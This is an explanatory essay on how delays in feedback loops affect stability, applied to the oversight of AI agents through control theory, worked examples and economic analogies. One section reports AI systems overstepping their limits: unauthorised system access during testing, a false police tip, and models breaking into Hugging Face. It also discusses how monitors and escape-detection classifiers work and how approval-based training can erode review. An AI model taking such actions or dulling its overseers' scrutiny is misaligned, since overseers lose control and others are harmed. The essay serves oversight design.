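# Why adding delay to oversight or interaction loops can help or harm stability

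## Feedback loops, delay and stability in AI oversight

A feedback loop is a cycle in which someone or something observes a system's behaviour and uses the observation to change that behaviour. A thermostat and the room it controls form one, as do an AI system and its overseer, the person, program or institution that observes the system and corrects it. No overseer reacts at once, because logs take time to arrive, reviewers have queues, and new rules have to reach the machines that apply them. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback, has long dealt with such delays. Michiels, in *Delays effects in dynamical systems and networks*, notes that delay usually makes a control loop perform worse and can destabilise it, but that engineers sometimes add delay on purpose to stabilise a system that would otherwise oscillate.

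Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to collect prices from public websites. The company wants about 100 page requests an hour, enough to keep the price list current without overburdening the sites. A monitoring program counts the requests in the agent's logs and flags any hour that is far from this target. A human reviewer then decides whether to lengthen or shorten the list of sites the agent may open. That decision changes the agent's traffic, which the monitor counts again, completing the feedback loop.

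The state of this loop is the quantity the overseer is trying to control, here the true number of requests per hour. The target is 100. The observation is the monitor's count, which may be wrong or old, and the correction is the change to the list. Gain is how strongly the overseer corrects for a given observed error. A reviewer who removes ten sites for every ten surplus requests has a higher gain than one who removes one. The reaction delay is the total time from an event until its correction takes effect.

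Michiels illustrates the same parts with a person adjusting a shower. The target is a comfortable temperature, the observation is what the skin feels, the correction is a turn of the tap, and the delay comes from the water already in the pipe. Someone who keeps turning toward hot because the water still feels cold will soon make it far too hot, even though the tap and their sense of temperature both work properly. People who know the shower predict the effect of their last turn before making another.

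### What a loop does after a disturbance

Suppose the price agent runs steadily at 100 requests an hour until a large website changes its layout. The agent now needs more pages to find each price, so traffic jumps to 140, and the reviewer shortens the list. If traffic falls back to 100 and stays there, the loop is stable, meaning that it returns to its resting state after a small disturbance. Traffic may overshoot on the way, to 80, then 110, then 95, but the loop is still stable because the oscillation is shrinking. In a lasting oscillation, traffic keeps alternating, perhaps between 140 and 60, because each correction causes the next error. In a runaway, the errors grow, as when traffic goes from 140 to 40 to 190, until something outside the loop stops them, such as an engineer who switches the agent off. The error in a runaway can also grow in one direction if it reinforces itself and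 the corrections are too weak or too late to stop it.

Not all textbooks define stability this way. LibreTexts' *The Stability Problem* defines a stable system as one that produces a bounded output for any bounded input. Simple linear loops that meet one definition usually meet the other, but loops with hard limits may not. The list of sites cannot have fewer than zero entries, for example, so the agent's traffic could swing between its limits forever. The traffic would stay bounded, but an overseer would hardly call the loop stable when the traffic never settles.

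Delayed information does not always cause swings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses an oversight algorithm that updates its setting from reported losses. If every report arrives within a fixed number of rounds, the delay adds only an error that shrinks as the rounds accumulate. However, this guarantee concerns the average loss, which can stay on target while the loss in individual rounds swings around it.

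### Five things called delay

Delay can mean at least five different things. Some make the overseer's information older, some slow the correction, and others slow the agent itself.

| Kind of delay | Example | Overseer's information | Correction | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure waiting time | Log entries reach the monitor ten minutes late but intact | Older | Slower, if the wait comes after the decision | No change |
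| Gradual smoothing | The monitor reports an average over the past 24 hours | Partly older | Slower, if the overseer phases a change in | No change |
| Interval between checks | The reviewer reads flags once a day | Older, by up to one interval | Slower, since it waits for the next check | No change |
| Rate limit | The agent may open at most two pages a minute | Same age, but less happens meanwhile | Slower, if the cap applies to the overseer's changes | Slower |
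| Hold before action | A request to a new site waits an hour before it goes out | Same age, but possibly in time to stop the action | Slower, if the hold applies to the overseer's changes | Slower |

Pure delay and smoothing are easy to confuse. When traffic jumps from 100 to 140 requests, a monitor with a ten-minute delay shows nothing for ten minutes and then the whole jump. A 24-hour average starts to move immediately, but it rises by less than two requests in the first hour and takes a full day to reach 140. People smooth data because the average hardly reacts to a single odd hour.

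When checks are periodic, how long a problem goes unnoticed depends on when it arises. With a daily check, the delay ranges from almost nothing to nearly 24 hours, and averages 12 hours if problems arise at random times. Between checks, the last correction stays in force, whether or not it is still appropriate.

Rate limits and holds slow the agent without making the overseer's information any older, so the overseer is fewer actions behind. If the information is ten minutes old, the overseer is 2,000 actions behind an agent that takes 200 actions a minute, but only 20 behind one that takes two. If a hold is longer than the overseer's reaction delay, the overseer can correct an action before it happens. For example, a one-hour hold leaves enough time for a correction that takes 40 minutes.

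Adding a reviewer to a tool-using agent slows it down. In the tests of *Reinforced Agent* (2026), the average time per item rose from 1.27 to 7.87 seconds. On longer tasks of about 40 turns, it rose from 158.7 to 384.3 seconds.

Whether a delay helps or harms stability depends largely on where in the loop it falls. A 24-hour hold on granting an agent new permissions gives the overseer a day to object, but the same hold on removing permissions gives a misbehaving agent another day to use them.

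### The parts of the reaction delay

The reaction delay has four consecutive parts: logging, detection, decision and enforcement. Logging lasts until a monitor can read a record of the action. Detection then lasts until the alarm, decision until a person or system chooses a correction, and enforcement until the correction binds the agent. The monitoring latency is the logging time plus the detection time. Where a person decides, the review delay is the time between the case reaching that person and the decision.

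Detection accounted for most of the delay in some well-documented incidents of 2026. In January, an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real system during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant set. Anthropic found that set only in August, while assembling transcripts for the independent evaluator METR. The transcripts already existed, so faster logging would not have helped. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass sent 9.2 million of these to a second, and the search found no other cases as severe.

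An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on July 18. Anthropic discovered this more than two months later, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed the wrongful submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action and described the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Anthropic's correction was to cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

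A reaction delay can also last longer than the event, in which case a correction can only affect later incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and carried out about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

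Decisions can also be the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company checked its training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, and a human ruled on each flag. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and faults began to appear faster than they were repaired. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A wrong dismissal is worse than a slow decision in one respect, because the case leaves the queue and is not reviewed until it is flagged again.

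Enforcement can be very quick when software does it. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) tested software agents that adjust the division of radio capacity on a 5G test network with simulated radio. A new setting took a median of 0.265 seconds to reach the network. They estimate the delay around the whole loop at about 7 seconds, including 5 seconds for the agents' control cycle and about 1 second for observation. The control cycle is therefore about nineteen times as long as enforcement, which contradicts the paper's claim that enforcement is the dominant part of the delay.

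An overseer can also check an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Following the incidents it disclosed in July, the company built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Because the task has already ended, a slow human review delays work but gives the agent no further chance to act, though this holds only for attempts the classifier catches.

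Published measures of delay do not always cover all four parts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness, the software that supplies a language model with context and runs its tools, as the controller of a loop. It defines "control lag" as the number of steps between when an anomaly is detected and when a corrective signal reaches the model. That is a sensible way to compare harnesses, but it leaves out any delay before detection, which would exclude more than two months in the case of the Philadelphia tip.

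### Language models in control engineering

Engineers who put language models into the control loops of machines already describe these systems in terms of feedback, delay and stability. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey such systems in robotics, driving, power grids and communication networks, and favour an arrangement with two speeds. A conventional controller runs a fast inner loop that keeps the machine steady on a scale of milliseconds, while a language model acts as a slow supervisor, changing goals, limits or settings every few seconds or minutes. Between calls to the model, the inner loop keeps using the last settings it received.

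The survey matches the weaknesses of a language model to problems that control engineers have studied for decades. The model's response time acts as a delay, because its settings are based on data that are old by the time they arrive. A failed or timed-out call acts as a lost message, and the old settings stay in force. A cap on the number of calls acts as a channel of limited capacity. Wrong output needs separate treatment, because a message arrives and the controller may accept it. Du and Chan model wrong output as a disturbance of limited size.

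From this they derive the rule of thumb that if the inner loop can absorb limited disturbances and the model's errors stay limited, the machine ends up within some distance of its goal. That distance grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan offer this as a design template and state that it is not a theorem. The rule depends heavily on the assumption that errors stay limited, and they acknowledge that language models lack the built-in bounds that earlier analyses of learning controllers relied on. They call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

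In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) model separate delays within an agent for waiting on tools, computing a decision, updating the agent's parameters and re-planning its goals. An agent with more freedom to change its own methods brings more of these delays into the loop. Eslami and Yu argue that engineers cannot certify each mechanism separately and then assume that the combination is stable.

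In most of these designs, the language model supervises a machine that engineers understand well. In AI oversight, the roles are often reversed. A person is the slow supervisor and a language model is the fast system being supervised, which limits how much of the mathematics carries over.

### Settling on the wrong behaviour

A stable loop can settle on the wrong behaviour. In Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's experiment, for example, one agent enlarged a delay-sensitive service's share when its messages ran late, while another saved energy by cutting total capacity when some of it appeared unused. Each agent's behaviour was reasonable alone, but together they kept pushing total capacity up and down. The researchers then added an arbiter, a program that checks every proposed change before it reaches the network. The average swing in total capacity fell from 8.4 units to 0.4, and the share of measurement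 periods in which a second service missed its required data rate fell from 40.2% to 0.3%.

The service that the first agent was supposed to protect did no better with the arbiter. It missed its delay target in 92.9% of periods, against 84.5% without the arbiter and 82.8% with no agents. The test platform was noisy and the rates were high in every condition, so the differences between them deserve little weight, but the service clearly still missed its target most of the time in the calmer network. The experiment is also weak evidence that waiting improves stability, because the arbiter's rule against changing any setting that has changed in the past 8 seconds accounts for only 11 of its 548 rejections. The other 537 came from a rule that the shares may not add up to more than the total.

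Zhang and colleagues define a run as stable if its expected distance from the states that fit the goal never grows. This definition helps where someone can measure that distance, but even then, an agent stuck at a constant distance from its goal counts as stable.

Oversight by human approval can fail in a similar way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a potential feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as evidence of success and optimise a system for them. Training can then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to skim and discourage careful review. Approval rates could rise and level off, making the loop appear stable, while reviewers notice less and less. Shortening the review delay would not fix this, because reviewers would only approve the same plans sooner.

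## How delay turns correction into oscillation

In other loops, the length of the delay decides whether correction calms a system or keeps it swinging. The simplest such loop has one quantity to control, one overseer and one fixed delay. Take the price agent again, and let x be its surplus traffic, the number of requests per hour above the target of 100. Suppose the overseer adjusts the list of sites continuously, and cuts faster the more surplus it sees. The surplus then follows the equation

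dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ)

where dx/dt is the rate at which the surplus changes, k is the gain and τ (tau) is the reaction delay. With k = 0.5 per hour, an observed surplus of 40 leads the overseer to lower traffic by 20 requests per hour in the course of an hour. The minus sign means that the correction pushes against the error. The term x(t−τ) is the surplus as it stood τ hours ago, so the overseer may be pushing against an error that no longer exists. It makes no difference whether the τ hours pass before the overseer sees the surplus or after it decides. In a linear loop like this one the separate delays simply add up, as the lecture notes *Delay and delay margin* explain.

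### One jump, three delays

Suppose the surplus jumps from 0 to 40. With no delay, the surplus halves every 1.4 hours and never falls below zero. With a half-hour delay, the surplus stays at 40 for 30 minutes, then also sinks toward zero without crossing it.

With a delay of two hours, traffic stays at 140 for two hours. The overseer then cuts at the full rate for the next two hours, because it still sees the original surplus of 40. At hour 4 traffic is back on target, but the overseer sees the level from hour 2 and keeps cutting. Traffic falls to 80 at hour 6, climbs to about 109 just before hour 11, dips to about 96, and then settles near the target.

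With a delay of four hours, the full-rate cuts last from hour 4 to hour 8 and reduce traffic from 140 to 60. Traffic then reaches a low of 40 at hour 10 and a high of 183 between hours 17 and 18. Each swing is about 1.4 times as large as the one before. The overseer follows the same rule as in the other cases, and only the age of its information differs.

### Where the thresholds lie

To find the limits, guess that the surplus has the form x(t) = A·e^(λt), where A is its initial size and λ (lambda) is an unknown growth rate. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, takes the same route for a person adjusting the hot tap. Substituting the guess into the equation and cancelling what both sides share leaves

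λ = −k·e^(−λτ)

If λ is an ordinary negative number, the surplus shrinks without ever changing sign, so it does not overshoot. Writing λ as −s/τ turns the condition into s·e^(−s) = kτ. As s increases from zero, the left side rises to a maximum of 1/e, about 0.37, at s = 1 and then falls again. An ordinary solution therefore exists only while kτ is at most 1/e. (This assumes a jump from a steady state. An overseer who starts with a record full of large old errors can overshoot once even below this limit.)

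For larger values of kτ, λ has to be a complex number, a + iω, and the surplus moves in waves. The number ω (omega) is the frequency of the waves in radians per hour, with 2π radians to a full cycle. The number a determines whether they shrink or grow. They shrink if a is negative and grow if it is positive, so the boundary lies at a = 0, where the condition becomes

iω = −k·cos(ωτ) + i·k·sin(ωτ)

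The left side has no real part, so cos(ωτ) must be zero, which first happens at ωτ = π/2. The sine is then 1, and matching the imaginary parts gives ω = k, so kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. One full cycle takes 2π/ω hours, which equals 4τ.

For an overseer with k = 0.5 per hour, overshoot therefore begins at a delay of 0.74 hours and instability at 3.14 hours. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) shows that a small increase in delay can be enough to cause instability. With a gain of 5, oscillations shrink at a delay of 0.25 time units and grow at a delay of 0.33. The boundary is at 0.314.

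Michiels adds that this loop never regains stability at longer delays, although some other loops have stability windows and do.

### Trading strength against delay

Since only the product kτ matters, halving the gain doubles both limits.

| Gain (per hour) | Overshoot begins at | Instability begins at | Time to halve an error with no delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 hours | 1.57 hours | 0.69 hours |
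| 0.5 | 0.74 hours | 3.14 hours | 1.39 hours |
| 0.25 | 1.47 hours | 6.28 hours | 2.77 hours |

The same arithmetic gives the strongest correction a slow overseer can make without destabilizing the loop. If the whole reaction takes 24 hours, the loop overshoots when the overseer removes more than 1.5% of the observed error per hour, and it becomes unstable above 6.5% per hour.

The last column of the table shows that a weaker correction works more slowly. Delay also limits the speed of correction, whatever the gain. Michiels gives the fastest possible long-run decay rate as 1/τ, which means that the error shrinks by about 63% in each period of length τ. An overseer who corrects in this way with a 24-hour delay can't do better than about 63% a day in the long run. The best gain makes kτ exactly 1/e, the highest value that doesn't cause overshoot.

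A short delay is mildly helpful here because it eventually makes the surplus decay faster. With k = 0.5, the surplus decays at a rate of 0.5 per hour without delay, but eventually at about 0.71 per hour with a half-hour delay. The overseer is responding to an older, larger error than the one that remains, so it corrects more strongly than it would with fresh information. The faster decay comes only after an initial half hour in which nothing happens, and I would not count it as a reason to add delay, since raising k also speeds up the decay.

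### Reading the delay off the period

Engineers can use the fourfold relation between period and delay to diagnose a swing, because the period is often easier to measure than the delay. If the price agent's traffic rises and falls every 12 hours, an engineer should look for a reaction delay of about 3 hours. If logging, detection, decision and enforcement add up to only 40 minutes, either the engineer has missed some delay or the swing has another cause, such as customers' daily habits.

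The relation is exact only at the boundary. In the worked example, the period is about 4.7 delays when the delay is two hours and about 3.75 delays when it is four. The ratio of period to delay also changes if errors fade by themselves as well as through correction. In *Recitation 11*, Frazzoli (2010) analyses a loop of that kind with a one-second delay. At the boundary, it oscillates at 2.03 radians per second, so its period is only 3.1 delays.

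Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto (2026), in *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots*, tested the rule on roots of the plant *Arabidopsis*. These roots sense gravity and bend back toward the vertical, but the bending starts roughly two hours after the root senses that it is off course. On a gel surface, the roots often grow in waves. Under the rule, each wave should last four delays, or about eight hours. At published growth speeds of 0.241 to 0.445 millimetres per hour, a root should therefore grow 1.93 to 3.56 millimetres per wave. The most common measured length was 4.00 millimetres on tilted plates and 4.33 on vertical ones. Both are above the predicted range, though their confidence intervals overlap with it. Noronha and colleagues take this as support for the rule, but the support is fairly weak, because a length of 4.00 millimetres would need a delay of between 2.2 and 4.1 hours,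 and other explanations of the waves could produce similar lengths.

### Phase and the delay margin

Engineers usually explain the limit through phase, the position of a wave within its cycle. A full cycle is 360 degrees, and a delay sets a wave back by the fraction of the cycle it takes up. A three-hour delay is an eighth of a daily cycle, or 45 degrees, but half of a six-hour cycle, or 180 degrees. The same delay therefore disturbs the correction of fast fluctuations much more than slow ones.

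A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes traffic up when it is already too high. In the price agent's loop, the correction lags by a quarter of a cycle even without any delay, because the overseer controls how fast traffic changes, not its level. Traffic keeps falling as long as the overseer sees a surplus, so it is lowest when the observed surplus reaches zero. A delay of a quarter of the period brings the total lag to half a cycle, which is where the factor of four comes from.

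Strength matters too, since a wave that comes back in step but much smaller will die out. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a wave returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. The phase margin is the additional lag that a wave of this frequency can take before it returns in step and sustains itself. A delay of τ adds a lag of ω·τ, so the extra delay a stable loop can take is

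delay margin = phase margin ÷ crossover frequency

with the phase margin in radians. For the overseer with k = 0.5 per hour, the crossover frequency is 0.5 radians per hour and the phase margin without delay is a quarter cycle, or π/2 radians. Dividing gives 3.14 hours, the same limit as before.

The formula is most useful when the loop already has some delay. If the overseer takes two hours to react, that delay uses up one radian of the phase margin and leaves 0.57, so the delay margin is 1.14 hours. If a company added one more hour of review, the loop would still be formally stable, but its oscillations would fade slowly. Each cycle would last about 12 hours and be nearly nine-tenths as large as the one before.

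A higher gain usually shrinks the delay margin because it raises the crossover frequency and often reduces the phase margin. In an exercise in *Delay and delay margin*, a loop has a phase margin of about 100 degrees at a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second, so it tolerates 3.49 seconds of extra delay. Multiplying the gain by ten moves the crossover to about 5 radians per second and cuts the phase margin to about 85 degrees. The delay margin falls to 0.296 seconds, roughly a twelfth of what it was.

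For loops with several crossover frequencies, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) divides each phase margin by its own frequency and takes the smallest result as the delay margin, since the loop becomes unstable once an oscillation at any of these frequencies sustains itself. For digital controllers, it recommends a delay margin of at least one sampling interval, with three-quarters of an interval as the absolute minimum. If the same standard suits human review, a loop with a daily review should remain stable with an extra day of delay.

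A loop tolerates more delay when errors fade by themselves. Frazzoli's example is a system that returns to its target on its own, plus a correction whose strength, the gain, can be adjusted. Without delay, the loop is stable at any gain. With a delay of one second, the gain has to stay below 2.26, and *Delay and delay margin* finds a limit of about 8.4 for the same system with a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the gain is below 1, every wave returns smaller than it started, so the loop has no crossover frequency and no delay can destabilise it. An overseer of a system that mostly corrects itself can therefore be slow if its corrections are also gentle. The limits are tighter when errors grow on their own.

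When the phase margin is too small, Frazzoli suggests lowering the gain or adding phase lead, which means responding to the direction the error is moving as well as its size. An overseer with phase lead would ease off the cuts while traffic is still above target but falling quickly. But trends are noisier than levels, so phase lead needs decent data.

### What happens past the boundary

The linear equation predicts that oscillations past the boundary grow forever, but real loops run into limits. In the example with a four-hour delay, the low after the peak of 183 would be about 115 below target, or minus 15 requests per hour, which is impossible. Once traffic hits zero, the equation no longer describes it.

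In many loops, the oscillation stops growing and settles into a cycle of fixed size. In Noronha and colleagues' root model, the correction is proportional to the sine of the root's angle, so it is nearly proportional to small errors but levels off for large ones. The swings grow until the correction, averaged over a cycle, is too weak relative to the error for the delay to amplify them further. At kτ = 2, the paper's approximate formula gives swings of about 78 degrees to either side of the vertical. In simulations, three other response curves that weaken relative to the error as it grows also produced bounded cycles, with a period close to four times the delay. With the sine response and a much higher gain, the motion became chaotic.

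The S-shaped response that Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studies gives a similar result. An institution punishes rule-breaking agents on the basis of an old alarm signal, and near equilibrium the share of rule-breakers obeys the same delayed equation, with the same limit of π/2. Itkin proves that bounded cycles emerge just past the limit for every admissible setting of the response curve. (Groups of verifier agents that correct in discrete rounds need a stepwise version of the equation.)

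All-or-nothing correction oscillates with any delay, however short. *Exploring delay dynamics with a programmable electronic delay circuit* (Perez, Werkheiser and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit that always pushes at full strength, in a direction set by the sign of the delayed error. Even a tiny error triggers the full response, so the gain near the target is in effect infinite. The circuit settled into a triangular wave with a period of exactly four delays and a size proportional to the delay. Suppose a rule always changes the price agent's traffic by 10 requests per hour each hour, downward if the last reading was above 100 and upward if it was below. With a two-hour delay, traffic would swing between 80 and 120 every eight hours, indefinitely, and halving the delay would halve the swing but not remove it.

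A large enough disturbance can destabilize some nonlinear loops that are stable under linear analysis. *Hopf bifurcation and period functions for Wright-type delay differential equations* (Balázs and Röst, 2018) analyzes corrections of the form x + Bx² + Cx³, where B and C describe how the response departs from proportionality. All these corrections have the same linear part, and hence the same stability boundary at π/2, so linear analysis can't distinguish between them. If C is less than about 1.30·B², a stable cycle appears just past the boundary, and its amplitude grows gradually from zero. If C is greater, an unstable cycle exists just below the boundary. Disturbances smaller than this cycle die out, but larger ones grow.

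When B = 0, a negative C means the overseer responds less than proportionally to large errors. A positive C means it responds more than proportionally, like someone who handles small deviations calmly but panics at big ones. Near the limit, a loop with a positive C could pass every test with small disturbances and still fail after a large one. Balázs and Röst's criterion applies only near the boundary, so it does not determine whether the growing swings would end in a larger cycle or continue until something breaks.

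### When a late correction is worse than none

Late correction can also do harm without causing instability. In his 1953 essay *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*, Milton Friedman made this case against government attempts to smooth out booms and slumps. Okun (1972), in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism*, quotes Friedman's three lags: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effect. These correspond closely to detection, decision and enforcement in AI oversight.

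To see the condition, suppose the price agent's traffic fluctuates at random around its target, and scale the fluctuation so that its variance, the average squared deviation, is 1. The overseer estimates what traffic would have been without any intervention and subtracts g times the deviation from τ hours ago. Because it responds to the underlying fluctuation and not to the corrected traffic, the correction does not feed back on itself and can never build up into a growing oscillation. What remains is x(t) − g·x(t−τ). If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the fluctuation and its own value τ hours earlier, the remaining variance is

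1 + g² − 2gρ

The correction adds g² to the variance and removes 2gρ by matching the current fluctuation, so it reduces the variance only if g is below 2ρ. It works best at g = ρ, where the remaining variance is 1 − ρ².

Suppose the correlation fades as ρ = e^(−τ/T), with T = 10 hours. At a delay of 5 hours, ρ is 0.61, and an overseer who tries to cancel the whole observed deviation (g = 1) leaves 0.79 of the original variance. At 10 hours, ρ is 0.37, and full correction leaves 1.26, so the variance of the traffic is about a quarter higher than with no overseer. Full correction breaks even at 6.9 hours, where ρ is one half. An overseer who uses g = ρ instead would leave 0.63 of the variance at 5 hours and 0.86 at 10. This smaller correction never increases the variance, but it barely reduces it at long delays.

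When a fluctuation follows a regular cycle, whether correction reduces it depends on the delay as a fraction of the cycle. Full correction reduces the fluctuation only if it arrives less than a sixth of a cycle late, which is four hours for a daily rhythm. If it arrives 12 hours late, it doubles the size of the swings and quadruples their variance.

Some economists disputed Friedman's conclusion that governments should follow fixed rules. In *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, Cooper and Fischer (1972) found that policy should respond more strongly when the average lag is longer. In their model, part of each period's deviation in output carries over into the next, and the policymaker responds to the latest deviation and its most recent change. Policy should be more cautious when the length of the lag varies unpredictably.

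The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Cooper and Fischer's lag makes policy take effect gradually rather than after a wait. Each policy move starts to work in the period it is made, and a longer lag spreads the same total effect over a longer time. When half of each deviation carries over to the next period, a move has 40% of its eventual effect at once under the shortest policy lag they examine and 10% under the longest. With a longer lag, the policymaker therefore has to make a larger move to achieve the same immediate effect. Friedman's g, by contrast, measures the size of the effect when it arrives. The policymaker in Cooper and Fischer's model also has observations that are never more than one period old and knows exactly how policy works, which makes active control look better than it is.

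Both analyses support cautious correction. Cooper and Fischer show that weak feedback always reduces variance compared with no response, as long as deviations tend to persist. In Friedman's formula, any g between zero and 2ρ does the same. When the information is one period old, the best policy in both analyses leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance. The case for a fixed setting is therefore strongest when deviations vanish quickly by themselves and the short-run effect of a correction is hard to predict. Okun lists both among the conditions under which fixed rules are optimal.

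## How delay can calm an oscillation, and why a moderate delay can be worst

The loops described so far oscillate only because corrections arrive late, and once the delay is long enough to destabilise them, more delay does not make them stable again. In systems that tend to oscillate even without delay, more delay can restore the stability that a little delay destroyed, so a moderate delay can be worse than either a short or a long one.

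The price agent would have such a rhythm if it set its own pace. Suppose it raises its traffic whenever the price list is staler than the company wants and lowers it whenever the list is fresher. If a disturbance leaves the list stale, traffic climbs until the list is as fresh as the company wants. By then traffic is well above target, so the list becomes fresher than it needs to be, and the agent slows down and overshoots in the other direction.

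Let x be the surplus traffic and s the excess staleness. With time in hours and convenient units for the rest, the agent follows

ds/dt = −x

dx/dt = s − 0.1x

The small term −0.1x stands for some tendency of traffic to return to target anyway. The two equations combine into one,

x″ + 0.1x′ + x = 0

where x′ is how fast the surplus changes and x″ is how fast x′ changes. A weight on a spring with a little friction obeys the same equation. The traffic swings once every 2π hours, or about 6.3, and each cycle is about 27% smaller than the last.

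Now add an overseer who sees traffic counts that are τ hours old. When it sees a surplus it relaxes the freshness requirement, at a rate of 0.2 times that surplus, which gives the agent less reason to hurry. The loop becomes

x″ + 0.1x′ + x + 0.2x(t−τ) = 0

### Why timing turns a push into a brake

By analogy with a spring, engineers call x the position and x′ the speed. A force that opposes the speed is called damping, and it takes energy out of the swings. The overseer's correction opposes the position, so without delay it acts like a stiffer spring. It shortens the cycle to 5.7 hours but does not make the swings die out sooner.

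A delay changes this because, in a regular swing, the old position indicates the present speed. Three-quarters of a cycle after a peak, traffic is rising through its target at full speed. An overseer who reacts to the old peak at that moment pushes down on rising traffic, which slows it. If the overseer reacts only a quarter of a cycle after the peak, traffic is falling through its target, and the same downward push makes it fall faster.

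For a swing of frequency ω, trigonometry makes this exact:

x(t−τ) = cos(ωτ)·x − (sin(ωτ)/ω)·x′

A correction of strength k therefore changes the damping by −k·sin(ωτ)/ω and the stiffness of the spring by k·cos(ωτ). The damping falls when the delay is less than half a cycle and rises when it is between half a cycle and a whole one, and the pattern repeats for longer delays. A correction that is three-quarters of a cycle late acts at the same point in the swing as one that is a quarter of a cycle early, so it supplies the phase lead that engineers otherwise get by responding to trends.

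This first-order result assumes that the correction and the damping are both weak compared with the spring, so that the swing stays close to a regular wave over one cycle. *Delayed Feedback Control near Hopf Bifurcation* (Atay, 2007) proves that the approximation correctly predicts whether the system is stable when both are weak enough.

### Example one: a delay of 1.5 hours is worse than 4.5

With ω taken as 1, the first-order formula gives the loop above a total damping of 0.1 − 0.2·sin τ. The damping is negative, and the swings grow, whenever sin τ exceeds one half, which first happens for delays between 0.52 and 2.62 hours.

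The exact limits come from the method of the previous section. Substituting x = e^(iωt) gives two conditions:

cos(ωτ) = (ω² − 1)/0.2

sin(ωτ) = ω/2

Squaring and adding these equations removes the delay and leaves ω⁴ − 1.99ω² + 0.96 = 0. This has two positive solutions, a fast swing with ω = 1.081 and a slow one with ω = 0.906. Putting each back into the cosine and sine equations shows that the fast swing can persist when the delay is 0.53 hours plus any whole multiple of 5.81 hours, and the slow swing when it is 2.95 hours plus any whole multiple of 6.93 hours.

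*Stability and Bifurcation in the Harmonic Oscillator with Multiple, Delayed Feedback Loops* (Campbell, 1999) solves this problem for a general damped oscillator with delayed feedback on position, speed or both. Its theorem shows that, in this loop, an oscillation starts to grow when the delay increases past a boundary of the fast swing, and one stops growing when the delay increases past a boundary of the slow swing. The loop therefore has several stability windows, which are ranges of stable delays bordered by unstable ones.

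| Stable delays (hours) | Length of window | Unstable delays that follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 to 2.95 |
| 2.95 to 6.34 | 3.39 | 6.34 to 9.88 |
| 9.88 to 12.15 | 2.28 | 12.15 to 16.81 |
| 16.81 to 17.97 | 1.16 | 17.97 to 23.74 |
| 23.74 to 23.78 | 0.04 | All above 23.78 |

The windows end because the fast boundaries are 1.12 hours closer together than the slow ones, which makes each window after the second row 1.12 hours shorter than the one before. Beyond 23.78 hours, the next fast boundary (29.59) comes before the next slow one (30.67). A second oscillation therefore starts to grow before the first stops growing, and from then on at least one is always growing.

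The differences inside the windows are also large. With no delay, the swings halve in size about every 14 hours. With a delay of 1.5 hours, they grow by about 31% per cycle. With a delay of 4.5 hours, they halve every 4.3 hours, so the slow overseer calms the traffic about three times as fast as one that acts immediately.

The agent would also have settled without an overseer, though slowly. So at a delay of 1.5 hours, only the correction makes the traffic unstable.

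A small enough gain is safe at every delay, as in Frazzoli's self-correcting loop. The limit here is 0.0999 by Campbell's formula, which to first order is the gain that can just cancel the natural damping of 0.1. Any oscillator with natural damping has such a limit.

### Cooke and Grossman's theorem and a power grid

*Discrete delay, distributed delay and stability switches* (Cooke and Grossman, 1982) is usually credited with the idea that a system can switch between stable and unstable more than once as a delay grows. *Time Delay in the Swing Equation* (Scholl, Gröll and Hagenmeyer, 2019) restates their theorem for an oscillator whose overseer opposes old speeds instead of old positions. If the delayed damping is weaker than the immediate damping, the oscillator is stable at every delay. If it is stronger, the oscillator switches between stable and unstable a finite number of times as the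 delay grows and then stays unstable, for the same reason as in example one.

When the correction acts on speed, the worst delay is instead half a cycle, because a brake that comes half a cycle late pushes in the direction of motion. A delay of a whole cycle is harmless or nearly so. Predicting whether a delayed correction will calm a system therefore requires knowing which quantity it acts on, as well as the delay and the length of the cycle.

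Schäfer, Grabow and colleagues (2015), in *Taming Instabilities in Power Grid Networks by Decentralized Control*, found this pattern in a model of a small electricity grid with one producer and three consumers. The grid's frequency rises when there is too much power and falls when there is too little. The price of electricity in the model depends on the frequency, so customers use more when power is plentiful and less when it is scarce, after some delay. Their response can damp the grid's natural swings, but with a delay of around one second, half the period of those swings, it amplified them. At some longer delays the grid was stable again.

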